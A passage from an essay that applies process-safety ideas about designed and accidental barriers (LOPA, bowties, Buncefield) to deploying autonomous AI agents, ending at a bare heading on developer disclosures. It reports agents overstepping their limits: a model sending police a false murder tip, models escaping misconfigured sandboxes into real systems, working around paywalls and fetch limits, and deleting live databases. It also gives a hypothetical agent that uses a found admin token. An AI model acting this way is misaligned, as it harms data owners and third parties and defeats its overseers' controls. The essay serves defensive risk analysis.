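# Telling designed barriers from accidental ones when deploying autonomous agents

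## What is a barrier, and what is only a circumstance?

Process safety is the branch of engineering that works to prevent explosions, fires and toxic releases at refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms. Much of the work concerns barriers, which are the valves, walls, alarms and human checks that keep a fault from causing an accident. Engineers try to distinguish a barrier that somebody planned and maintains from a lucky circumstance with the same effect, because the absence of an accident doesn't show which one prevented it. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands, calling tools or using websites. Agents sometimes do things they should not without harming anyone, so companies that run them now need to make the same distinction.

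On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of those pages had a tip form. The tip never reached an investigator. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

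That outcome alone has two possible explanations. Anthropic might have built and tested a check that keeps false reports from reaching the police, or something at the receiving end, outside Anthropic's control, might have caught this particular tip. The evidence points to the second explanation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the agent's instructions, which forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with others that had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of what happened, but it does not help predict what would happen to a second tip, worded a little differently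 and sent to another city's police.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. When the model decides to submit a form, the harness sends it. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep those actions from reaching other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* uses "sandbox escape" to mean that a model has exploited a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems outside it. Either the harness or the sandbox would have been a natural place to stop the Philadelphia tip, since a harness can refuse to send a form and a sandbox can block all access to the live web.

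### What "planned" means

The Oxford English Dictionary defines a barrier as an obstruction "erected (or serving)" to bar the way, which includes things that nobody put there for that purpose. Engineers needed a narrower definition. In the early 2000s, Norway's petroleum regulator required barriers of the offshore industry without having clearly defined them, and specialists disagreed about what counted. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, surveyed usage in several industries, found no agreed definition and proposed defining barriers as physical or non-physical means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or ...". Preventing an event means making it less likely, controlling it means limiting its extent or duration, and mitigating it means reducing its effects.

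The important word is "planned", which Sklet takes to imply that at least one purpose of the measure is to reduce risk. A pipe on an oil platform exists to carry hydrocarbons, but it is also meant to keep them out of the air, so it can be a barrier against a leak. Guidance on risk analysis from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes a different case, a small instrument building with nitrogen lines running into it. A broken line could leave the air short of oxygen. The building's ventilation system runs continuously, but it is "designed for temperature control purposes only". The moving air may well dilute a small leak, but nobody planned for it to, so by Sklet's test the ventilation is not a barrier against suffocation, even if it helps.

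Sklet also ties each barrier to a particular hazard or sequence of events, and cites the Norwegian rule that a company must know which barriers it has established and what function each should fulfil. This helps classify the spam marking in the Philadelphia case, which somebody presumably planned to keep junk away from detectives. The marking is a barrier in the full sense in a scenario (one specific path from a first event, through whatever fails to stop it, to one specific harm) where an advertiser floods the tip line. In the scenario where a company's agent makes up a witness statement, the company had not planned the marking and could not have named its function. Sklet does not discuss whose plan counts, but for anyone deploying an agent, the useful reading is that "designed" describes a measure in a given scenario, from the standpoint of whoever relies on it, so a filter that is a designed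 barrier for one party can be accidental protection for another.

A barrier function is the job a barrier does, which Sklet prefers to state as a verb and a noun, such as "close flow" or "stop engine". A barrier system is what somebody designs and installs to do that job. A barrier element is a part that cannot do the job alone, like a single gas detector in a shutdown system. For an agent, the function might be "block submission". The system could then consist of an action classifier and harness code. The classifier is an automatic check, often another AI model, that reviews each action before it runs, and the harness code holds back and discards any action the classifier rejects. The classifier would be only an element, because it cannot block an action without code to enforce its verdict. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), AIChE's process-safety arm, similarly divides active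 protection into a sensor, a decision and an action.

Some things affect risk only by making a barrier work better or worse. Sklet calls them risk influencing factors and gives as examples the competence of a third-party checker and the testing of gas detectors. A check of newly assembled pipework is a barrier because it can catch a bad joint, and the checker's competence affects how well the check works. Similarly, a person who must approve every payment an agent makes is a barrier, and that person's training and the length of the approval queue are risk influencing factors.

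Without a distinction between barriers and circumstances, the list of barriers has no end. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) reports this objection to the Norwegian regulator's definition, which covers any technical, operational or organisational element intended to reduce the possibility of a specific error, hazard or accident, or to limit its harm. Maintenance, training and audits all fit that definition. The regulator responded by treating these as performance influencing factors, a separate category from the barrier elements they affect.

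### Where definitions differ

Hauge and Øien compare several definitions of a barrier that differ in substance. The classification society DNV GL requires a measure to have the "explicit purpose" of preventing a hazard or reducing its effects. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Hauge and Øien work, reserves the word for planned measures that regain control or limit consequences after something has gone wrong. SINTEF classes anything that keeps the plant within normal limits before that point as inherent safety or a control measure. Under its definition, an agent that never receives a password would have a safer design rather than a barrier, though DNV GL's definition could cover the same decision if somebody withheld the password for safety reasons.

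Definitions also differ on whether barriers must be independent of each other. CCPS and IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, include independence between protection layers in the definition, but Sklet does not. Norwegian regulations do not make independence a condition of being a barrier, but where a company needs more than one barrier, they require "sufficient independence" between them. According to the official guidelines, this means that a single fault or incident should not disable several important barriers at once. Two classifiers that run on the same underlying model could therefore count as two barriers under Sklet's definition and perhaps only one protection layer under CCPS's.

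Intention is the more common ground for excluding accidental protection, though not quite a universal one. Definitions that use "planned", "intended" or "explicit purpose" all exclude it. But the European research project ARAMIS, as quoted by Sklet, defined a safety barrier as a system element that prevents, limits or mitigates the release of a hazardous agent, without mentioning intention. That definition, read literally, might include the temperature-control ventilation.

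### Independent protection layers

CCPS's strict definition belongs to layer of protection analysis (LOPA). *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes LOPA as a simplified form of quantitative risk analysis. Bridges and Dowell were among the method's originators. LOPA normally starts from a broader hazard study that has already listed the ways a plant could go wrong. The analyst takes one of those scenarios and estimates how often its first event happens, how severe the outcome would be and how likely each protective layer is to fail. The analyst then combines these estimates, which are deliberately rounded to the nearest power of ten, into a risk to compare with the company's goal. The result shows whether the company needs more layers and how much each layer has to reduce the risk.

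Only an independent protection layer gets credit in this calculation as a protective measure. It is a device, system or action that can by itself keep the scenario from reaching the harm, whatever the first event was and whatever the other layers do. Everything else people point to is a safeguard, a looser word for any measure said to reduce risk. Bridges and colleagues list seven attributes that turn a preventive safeguard into an independent protection layer, and the glossary of P2SAC, Purdue University's process-safety centre, has the same seven:

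1. Independence: neither the first event nor the action of another layer affects how it performs.
2. Functionality: it can respond successfully to a specific abnormal condition.
3. Integrity: it provides the risk reduction that one can reasonably expect from its design and management.
4. Reliability: it will operate as intended, under stated conditions, for a stated period.
5. Validation and audit: people inspect, test and maintain it, and keep the records that demonstrate this.
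6. Access security: physical and administrative controls make it hard to alter by mistake or without permission.
7. Management of change: somebody formally reviews, documents and approves each modification beforehand, unless it is a like-for-like replacement.

The last three are as much about the organisation as about the device, and they are where the Philadelphia spam mark most clearly fails to qualify as a barrier. It was independent of Anthropic's harness, and it functioned on July 18. But Anthropic could not test it on a schedule or guard its settings, and had no right to be consulted if the website's operators decided to loosen it.

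### The discipline's names for helpful circumstances

LOPA also has terms for much of what we call luck. An enabling condition is a state that must be present for a scenario to proceed but is neither a failure nor a protection layer. Bridges and colleagues give the example of an eight-hour batch reaction in which loss of cooling can cause a runaway only during one critical two-hour period. The enabling condition is that the reaction is in that period. If the cooling fails at another time and somebody notices and repairs it before the critical period begins, there is no runaway.

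A conditional modifier is a probability that analysts include when they measure harm in deaths or damage instead of in releases of material. The usual ones are the chances that a vapour cloud ignites, that people are nearby, and that those people die. As a rough rule, AIChE places enabling conditions before the release and conditional modifiers after it. In the nitrogen building, some leaks would be too small to make the air dangerous. The analyst can represent the fraction that would be dangerous as a "probability of hazardous atmosphere", a conditional modifier, without treating it as installed protection.

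If sending the tip counts as the release, the Philadelphia case has both an enabling condition and a conditional modifier. The enabling condition was the random choice of a page with a police form, since the agent could not have sent a false murder tip from most web pages. The conditional modifier was the chance that an investigator would read the tip and act on it. Practitioners disagree about whether an analysis should take credit for such factors, and Bridges and colleagues mostly advise against it.

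Neither term is an exact synonym for an accidental barrier, which is a circumstance that stops or limits a harm although nobody put it there or maintains it for that purpose. A designed barrier is a measure planned to stop or limit a named harm, with an owner and a way of checking that it works. A low conditional modifier can be the result of a designed barrier. For example, the chance of ignition may be small because a plant happens to have few sparks, or because engineers built a system to disconnect ignition sources when gas escapes. Sklet lists such a system among the barriers in a typical leak scenario, and AIChE notes that control of ignition sources can appear as a barrier in a diagram of the accident. Somebody therefore has to check whether a low "probability of ignition" is the result of design.

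### Designed or not, working or not

Whether a barrier is designed or accidental doesn't settle how reliable it is. The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, followed the failure of a designed one. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, written on behalf of the British regulators, recounts that on the night of December 10, 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank whose level gauge had stuck. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded an alarm, but it did neither. The switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was there to deter tampering. In Sklet's terms, they had omitted a barrier element without knowing that it was one.

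More than 250,000 litres escaped. With no wind to disperse it, the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after six on Sunday morning. The retaining walls around the tanks, another designed barrier, then leaked fuel and firefighting chemicals into the ground. The blast injured over 40 people but killed nobody, which the Competent Authority attributes partly to the hour, when the neighbouring industrial area was relatively quiet. According to an article from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the same event could have injured or killed hundreds during weekday hours. The equipment built to prevent a disaster failed, and timing that nobody had planned kept the harm from being far worse.

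AI agents also encounter both designed and accidental barriers. Anthropic has deployed a classifier to flag models' attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which planned isolation failed and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The tests should have had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured them and left the connection live. The company's October report also mentions models that worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. A fee is meant to bring in money, so it is only an accidental restraint on somebody else's agent.

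The table below was made for this comparison and is not a standard process-safety tool. Its rows show whether something was designed, and its columns show whether it worked.

| | It worked | It did not work |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for this harm | Plant: an emergency shutdown valve that closes when a leak occurs. Agent: a classifier that flags an escape attempt and blocks the command. | Plant: the Buncefield high-level switch without its padlock. Agent: a test environment meant to be offline but connected to the internet by mistake. |
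| Not designed for this harm | Plant: the early Sunday hour that kept people away from Buncefield. Agent: the spam mark on the false murder tip. | Plant: the wind, which might have dispersed the Buncefield vapour and was not blowing. Agent: a website's fee, which a model worked around. |

A measure's row is fairly stable, because its purpose in a scenario changes only when somebody adopts, documents and takes charge of it. Its column can change from one occasion to the next. A switch that failed one night may have worked the night before, and the classifier belongs in the left column only for the attempts it flags.

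The question "Did it work?" also combines two questions that Sklet separates. Functionality is the effect a barrier has when it operates under given conditions, and reliability is the chance that it operates when needed. A shutdown valve that always closes but leaks internally is perfectly reliable but only partly effective. A gas detector's reliability is the chance that it signals once gas reaches it, while the number and location of detectors determine whether gas reaches one at all. Likewise, a classifier can fail to flag a harmful action that it reviews, or it can be placed in a part of the harness through which the harmful action never passes.

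## Why not rely on circumstances that have always held?

LOPA works by multiplication. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten years, a shutdown valve fails to stop it one time in a hundred, and people are near the release one time in ten. The estimated frequency of injury is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 a year, or once in 10,000 years. The result is the same if the valve fails one time in ten and people are nearby one time in a hundred. A manager who sees only the final figure can't tell how much of it depends on a valve that somebody tests every year and how much on where people happen to be standing.

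Bridges and colleagues think companies should mostly leave conditional modifiers and enabling conditions out of the multiplication. A company can test a valve on a schedule and keep the results, but it rarely has a way to test the chance that someone is nearby. Usually nobody notices when that chance changes, because the change doesn't go through the formal review that switching to a different valve would.

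*Beating Luck* (Kalabaliki, 2018) shows how easily an estimated probability can go out of date. In oil and gas plants, a vehicle driving into leaked gas is a fairly common cause of ignition. If a vehicle is on the premises for a quarter of the day, Kalabaliki puts the chance of ignition at 25%. An analyst could enter that number in good faith, and then a construction project could start next to the plant, with trucks coming and going all day. The true figure would then be much higher, but the construction manager would have no reason to know that the old one exists. Bridges and colleagues describe a similar change over a much shorter time, in which someone issues a welding permit when nothing flammable is around, but operating conditions then change and flammable material reaches the sparks. They report that they have not yet found an operating company that really manages changes to these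 factors or re-checks them often enough.

The same thing can happen around an agent. Suppose a company lets an agent tidy its cloud storage, and feels safe because the customer backups need a password that the agent doesn't have. A few months later, an engineer saves the password in a file that the agent can read, to avoid typing it. The engineer hasn't touched the agent, its instructions or its harness, so a review that covers only those three would miss the change.

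### When the fault and the exposure come together

Multiplying by the chance that people are present assumes that their whereabouts are unrelated to the accident, but the two are often linked. If an operator's mistake causes the release, the operator is probably standing next to it. If an alarm sounds first, people may walk over to investigate. Bridges and colleagues mention an incident that happened at shift change, while staff were troubleshooting a problem. Operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from two shifts were there, far more people than analysts would typically assume in a LOPA.

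Their rules therefore set the probability of presence at 1 in cases like these. They allow 0.1 only if the area is remote or restricted, people spend less than an hour a day there, and no alarm would draw anyone in when the release happens. The paper is not quite consistent, because it recommends never using the factor to reduce risk, but its conclusion suggests teaching the rules to people who lead hazard studies.

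An agent's exposure can be correlated with its faults in the same way. Suppose a test database holds real customer records in only one week out of ten. Engineers copy the records in when they can't reproduce a bug any other way, and in those same weeks they give an agent wide permissions and ask it to find the bug. One in ten is accurate over the year, but it badly understates the chance that real records are in the database when the agent is working there.

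### The time-at-risk error

In the batch reaction from the previous section, cooling is critical for only two hours out of eight. Bridges and colleagues warn in capitals against multiplying the frequency of cooling failures by the fraction of the year those two-hour periods take up. The equation they print with this warning calculates the fraction as the number of batches a year, times two hours, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year.

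Suppose a plant runs 1,095 batches a year, back to back, and critical periods take up a quarter of that time. If cooling fails once in ten years, the equation gives one runaway in forty years. That would be correct if somebody found and repaired every failure that began outside a critical period before the next critical period started. But somebody might close a cooling-water valve in the first hour of a batch without any instrument showing it. The reaction doesn't need cooling yet, so it carries on normally, and the operators find out when it runs away. If every failure goes unnoticed like this, each one lasts until the next critical period, and the plant has a runaway once in ten years.

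The error is larger for a plant that runs less often. With 100 batches a year, the equation gives a fraction of about 0.023 and predicts a runaway roughly once in 440 years. If the cooling system fails just as often when the reactor is idle, and nobody checks it before starting a batch, the real rate is still about once in ten years.

Bridges and colleagues allow the fraction only for a revealed failure, one that an alarm or indicator makes apparent immediately or almost immediately. Some plants have alarms for low pressure and high temperature in the cooling water. They should also have a procedure that forbids operators to start the critical phase after such an alarm. With both in place, a plant can fairly take some credit for the short critical period, but that credit then depends on the alarms and the procedure, which are designed measures that the plant can test.

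An agent's permissions can contain the same kind of hidden fault. Suppose an agent answers questions about customer orders and, for one hour a month, deletes expired records from an archive. An engineer edits the access rules and accidentally allows the agent's account to delete from the live database as well. Nothing goes wrong for weeks, because the agent is only reading. But unless somebody finds the fault first, it will still be there when the next cleanup begins, and the live records will then be safe only if the agent picks the right target. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the estimated risk by 730 because the agent deletes things for only one hour in about 730. A harness could do the job of the cooling-water alarms by comparing the account's actual permissions with an approved list before each cleanup, and refusing to start if they differ.

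### How often analysts get it wrong

Bridges and colleagues reviewed about 200 LOPA scenarios at one large client, together with members of the client's hazard-analysis team. They concluded that the client had used the probability of personnel presence incorrectly about 90% of the time. The client was also wrong about 90% of the time when it used the probability of vessel rupture, which is the chance that a vessel bursts when the pressure inside exceeds its design limit. It used time at risk incorrectly essentially every time.

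The review shows that misuse of these factors can be nearly universal in a company that needs them to meet its risk targets. It doesn't give an error rate for the industry, because the reviewers judged the scenarios against the rules in their own paper and the client had an unusually strong reason to want low numbers. The client aimed to keep any scenario that could kill one person to once in 100,000 years, and any that could kill several to once in a million years. According to the paper, it could reach those targets only by using these factors.

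That fits what the three consultants have seen across about 200 clients. Companies that accept a single-fatality scenario once in 1,000 years generally use no modifiers or enabling conditions. When the target is once in 10,000 years, modifiers appear in about half the scenarios. When it is once in 100,000 years, companies use both modifiers and enabling conditions heavily. The consultants advise relaxing the target.

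Bridges and colleagues argue that the failure rates used in a LOPA are uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction, and that mistakes by the same operations and maintenance staff can disable several protections together. They therefore consider any calculated risk below once in 10,000 years meaningless. If they are right, a company that meets a strict target with numbers it can't check is no safer than one that meets a looser target with layers it tests. A critic could reply that the company should keep the strict target and add more layers, but Bridges and colleagues think the strictest targets are often impossible to meet.

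### The case for counting them

Not everyone in the field accepts this. When CCPS considered a proposal for a book on enabling conditions and conditional modifiers around 2010, Bridges and Dowell recommended against it. Many members of the committee in charge already used such factors, and they overruled the two. Bridges then joined the writing committee, where by his own account he mainly added warnings about misuse.

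The resulting guidance gives a serious reason for using modifiers. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* considers a company whose risk criteria call for best estimates instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. If the company assumes that every flammable release ignites when most would not, it overstates the risk, and each further modifier it omits increases the overstatement. Omitting two factors of one in ten makes a scenario look a hundred times worse than it is. The company might then buy another shutdown system for that scenario and have no money left to address a more dangerous scenario. AIChE calls this a "misallocation of risk-reduction resources".

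*Don't be Afraid of Conditional Modifiers* (2016) adds that these factors have a long history in full quantitative risk analysis. It recommends "a healthy respect for them" because misuse is dangerous. Chastain, of the chemical company Eastman, takes a similar view in *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, calling the factors some of the most contentious in LOPA but arguing that they allow more accurate modelling of the risk to people.

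The two sides still agree on some points. AIChE accepts that companies generally can't audit or functionally test a modifier as they would a protection layer. It advises against using one without adequate data, an analyst who understands it, and some means of keeping it valid over time. Bridges and colleagues don't assume that every release kills somebody. They prefer to include the odds of ignition, of someone being present and of death in the severity category for a release of a given size and condition. Both sides agree that entering those odds again as modifiers would count them twice.

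In practice, the disagreement is about who allows for luck. Under the originators' approach, the company does it once, when it writes its severity categories, whereas with explicit modifiers an analyst does it for every scenario, often with a target to meet. The 200-scenario review is a good argument for the originators' approach wherever nobody checks the analyst's work. AIChE's point about spending is strongest where good data exist, as they may for the ignition of a common fuel.

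Few companies that run agents could meet AIChE's conditions at present. Nobody has long records of how often a stranger's spam filter stops an agent's message, and the filter and the model may both change within months. AIChE also warns that an enabling condition can involve a short period with severe potential consequences, and advises managing this "peak risk" separately. If an agent has administrator rights for one hour a week, its average risk over the week may look small, but the company still has to manage the risk during that hour.

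### An early Sunday at Buncefield

The Maylands Industrial Estate, beside the Buncefield depot, was quiet when the explosion came early that Sunday. It had some 630 businesses employing about 16,500 people, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident* (2008). The explosion and fire destroyed the premises of 20 businesses with 500 employees. Another 60, with 3,500 employees, could not use their buildings during repairs. The vapour cloud had spread as far as a car park on the estate. Yet the Board counted 43 injuries, none of them serious. In its recommendations on emergency preparedness, the Board wrote that the incident caused no fatalities, "perhaps fortuitously".

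The timing of the explosion was lucky, but not extraordinarily so. If the estate was busy for ten hours on each weekday, that makes 50 of the 168 hours in a week, so an explosion at a random time had about a 30% chance of happening while it was busy. An analyst could reasonably have used that figure for the chance of a crowd next door. But nobody at the depot had arranged for the danger to fall at a quiet time. The Competent Authority found that control-room staff had little control over when or how fast fuel arrived through two of the three pipelines.

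The depot's equipment had also been failing for some time without an explosion. The tank's level gauge had stuck intermittently since its service in August 2005, and the site's managers and maintenance contractors responded ineffectively, with a series of temporary fixes. The backup high-level switch was an unrevealed failure, like the closed cooling-water valve. After periodic tests, workers left its lever unsecured, either in the inoperable position or free to fall into it. Nobody would notice this in daily operation, because the switch was needed only if a tank overfilled.

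### How people read a lucky escape

Kalabaliki lists remarks that operators on site often make, including that they have worked "without a lost time incident for a million man-hours". (A lost-time incident is an injury that keeps someone off work.) Such a record is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it feels. A circumstance that fails one time in ten will still hold ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Even a long record is a poor guide once the circumstance has changed.

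Experiments suggest that people don't make enough allowance for this. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students, and also NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got ratings similar to those of the successful one, and both got significantly better ratings than the one who failed.

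A second set of experiments tested what people did next. In one, a computer exercise, participants planned the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. Both groups received data on failures, but only one also saw a paragraph describing near misses, according to the online companion to Dillon and Tinsley's paper. That group tended to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley found that after a near miss without harm, participants felt less at risk, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimates of the probability of failure. This didn't fit well with the innocent explanation that the near miss had taught them something about the odds and they had sensibly adjusted. Showing people the right number may therefore not correct the bias, since they may know it already and still take the chance.

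Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found the same pattern with natural disasters. In their first study, people who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate ahead of a hurricane, and the near-miss information still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. According to a press release on Newswise, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters also chose less insurance after a near miss, and some participants chose none.

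These were responses to described situations, and real events may affect people differently, but one field finding is consistent with them. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites research on aftershock warnings after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that residents who came through the first shock without substantial damage tended to conclude that later threats would be limited too.

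But near misses may not always make people complacent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural science students in Ireland, found that of the 106 students who had had a close call on a farm in the past year, between 78% and 91% reported a higher perception of risk, depending on the hazard. The survey can't show that the close calls caused this, since students who do more dangerous work may have more close calls and also think more about danger.

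Part of the difference may lie in how people interpret the event. AIHA, an American association for occupational health specialists, describes a distinction that Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin draw between "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. People who see a near miss as resilient think good work prevented the accident, while people who see it as vulnerable think luck did. Someone at Anthropic could conclude from the false murder tip either that the police website's filtering works or that only a filter Anthropic had never tested kept the tip from a detective.

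People also seem to differ in which reading comes naturally to them. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. Respondents' scores helped predict how they reacted to a near-miss disaster scenario. If only one person reviews an agent's close calls, the verdict may depend partly on that person's tendency.

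## How do you list everything that stands between an agent and harm?

Reviewers are less likely to misread a close call if they already have a written list of what might have kept it from causing harm. Process-safety engineers often start such a list with a bowtie, a diagram of one kind of accident and the barriers before and after it.

### The bowtie diagram

The top event, the moment when people lose control of a hazard, is in the middle of the bowtie. The threats that can cause it are on the left, and the consequences that can follow are on the right. Lines run from each threat through the top event to each consequence, and the analyst draws barriers across the lines. Preventive barriers, on the left, keep threats from causing the top event, and recovery barriers, on the right, keep the top event from leading to serious consequences. According to ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies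 (SRM)* (2022), guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, the diagram combines two older tools: the fault tree, which traces the ways a system can break down, and the event tree, which starts from a single event and explores what could happen next.

ICAO warns users not to confuse the top event with the outcome. If an agent can reach a customer database, "we lost the customer records" is an outcome. A better top event would be "the live database carries out an unauthorised deletion", because the company might still recover from that.

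Bowties can also include escalation factors, which are conditions that defeat or weaken a barrier. If a person has to approve each of an agent's commands, a setting that approves them all automatically is an escalation factor.

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) describes how the Norwegian energy company Equinor uses the diagram. Equinor's barriers typically combine technical elements, such as an equipment shutdown system, with operational elements, which are safety-critical tasks that people perform. Equinor defines both separately for each installation. Companies that run agents should do the same for each deployment, since the same model can have very different credentials, tools and supervisors in different deployments.

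An ordinary bowtie diagram leaves out accidental protection. ICAO defines a barrier as a specific action to modify risk, so an expired password would not appear. After a close call, someone consulting the diagram might credit a barrier it shows instead of the expired password that stopped the agent.

### Making the inventory

The procedure below adapts the bowtie to include such circumstances. It is not a published standard.

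1. Name the harm, specifically enough that people would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Trace each path to it, step by step, from the first event.
3. Write down everything that would interrupt each path, whether or not anyone planned it.
4. For each item, record its function, its owner, its purpose, when somebody last tested it and what would make it disappear.

People tend to stop at the most obvious path to harm, so it helps to have a checklist of places where a path can begin. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, its planning, its memory, its tools, its coordination with other agents, the wider ecosystem it draws on, and governance. The survey covers deliberate attacks, but accidents can take the same routes. An attacker might plant a false note in an agent's memory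 weeks before it has any effect, and an accurate note that has gone out of date could mislead the agent in the same way.

In the third step, planned items are easier to list than unplanned ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual components of an agent system, including minimal permissions, narrowly scoped credentials, sandboxes, budgets, approval channels, ways to undo an action, and logs. An analyst can check which of these the deployment has.

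You can find accidental barriers by asking what each step toward the harm requires. To delete a record, for example, an agent needs a network route to the database, a valid credential, a command the database understands, and enough time and money to finish. If any of these is missing, its absence goes on the list of barriers.

### An example: the customer database

This example is illustrative, but similar accidents have happened. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that three months of customer data at the company PocketOS disappeared in nine seconds because of an AI agent. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

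Suppose a company asks a coding agent to remove duplicate accounts from a test database. The harm to avoid is the permanent loss of live customer records. Engineers also use the agent to investigate bugs, so its account can read the live database but can't delete anything from it.

On one path, the agent mistakes the live database for the test copy and uses its own account to try to delete records. On the other, it gets a "permission denied" error in the test database and looks for another way in. It finds an old script that contains an administrator token, which works like a password, and the address of the live database. The agent connects to that address and runs its cleanup.

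| Item | Function | Owner | Purpose | Last test | What would make it disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials | Deny deletion | Database team | Planned: keep the agent from changing live data | March, when a trial deletion failed | An engineer widens the account's permissions to fix a bug |
| Approval prompt | Hold command | Engineering manager | Planned: let a person reject a dangerous command | Never with a deletion inside a script | Engineers turn on automatic approval |
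| Action classifier | Block command | AI platform team | Planned: catch destructive commands | Last month, on 200 sample commands | The agent gets a tool whose calls bypass the classifier |
| Nightly backup | Restore records | Operations team | Planned: recover lost data | Full restore 14 months ago | Someone moves the copies to where the same token can delete them |
| Expired administrator token | Refuse login | Nobody | Not planned: tokens expire to limit theft | Never | Someone renews the token |
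| Command that fails because the live table has a different name | Stop deletion | Nobody | Not planned: left over from an old version | Never | The agent reads the error message and corrects the name |
| Spending limit | End run | Finance team, for costs only | Not planned: control costs | Never against a deletion | The company raises the limit or switches to a cheaper model |
| Engineer who happens to be watching | Interrupt run | Nobody | Not planned: the engineer is curious about the agent | Never | The company moves the job to the night |
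| Database rule against deleting customers with open orders | Reject deletion | Database team, for accurate orders only | Not planned: keep order records consistent | Never against an agent | The agent deletes the orders first |
| Analyst's old spreadsheet | Replace some records | Nobody | Not planned: a sales report | Never | The analyst tidies up old files |

The list shows which items stand on each path, which a count of ten would hide. Eight of them stand on both paths. The restricted credentials matter only if the agent uses its own account, and the expired token matters only if it uses the administrator's, so each path has nine. Listing an item doesn't mean it counts as protection, and the list alone doesn't give the chance of a loss.

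Only the backup and the spreadsheet come after the top event. In the PocketOS case, nine seconds would have left a watching engineer almost no time to react, and limiting the harm then depends on recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server. The show couldn't air, which suggests nobody had a complete copy to restore.

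For the same reason, the "last test" entry for the backup gives the date of the last full restore. A nightly success message shows only that the backup software wrote a file. A company that entered "last night" could still recover only some of its data, as in Antipov's case.

### Finding the items nobody planned

Failed or abandoned runs are a good place to look for unplanned barriers. The reviewer asks why each run didn't succeed, and keeps asking until the answer is something that could have been different. In the database example, a log might show "authentication failed", and the reviewer might then find that the token had expired. If the agent would have deleted live records with a valid token, the expiry belongs on the list.

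Successful runs are worth reading too, because they can show that an obstacle didn't stop the agent. In its October report on unintended actions, Anthropic mentions that Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anyone who had listed those limits as blocking a path to harm would need to correct the entry.

When Anthropic ran automated monitors over records of its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. For each misconfiguration, a reviewer should ask what prevented a compromise. Another barrier might have held, or the task might have given the model no reason to go further.

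A review can miss incidents if it leaves out some of the runs. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

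Few companies have that many transcripts, but the two-stage approach works at any size. For the database example, a reviewer could search every log for phrases such as "permission denied", "token expired" and "limit reached", and read the runs that contain them. It's better to include runs where nobody expects to find anything, since the same mistaken belief may be behind both that expectation and the missing safeguard.

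The next step is to compare the test environment with the live one. In the incidents above, trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would have revealed the open connection, but reading Claude's instructions would not have, because they described a simulation without internet access. The comparison should cover credentials, data, software versions, spending limits and working hours. If every test took place in the afternoon with an engineer at the next desk, and the live job will run at 3 a.m., the engineer was one of the barriers between the agent and harm.

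Logs record only the obstacles that some agent has already met. If no agent has tried the expired token, the logs won't show it being refused, and the analyst has to find that obstacle by asking what each step needs to succeed.

### What developers disclose

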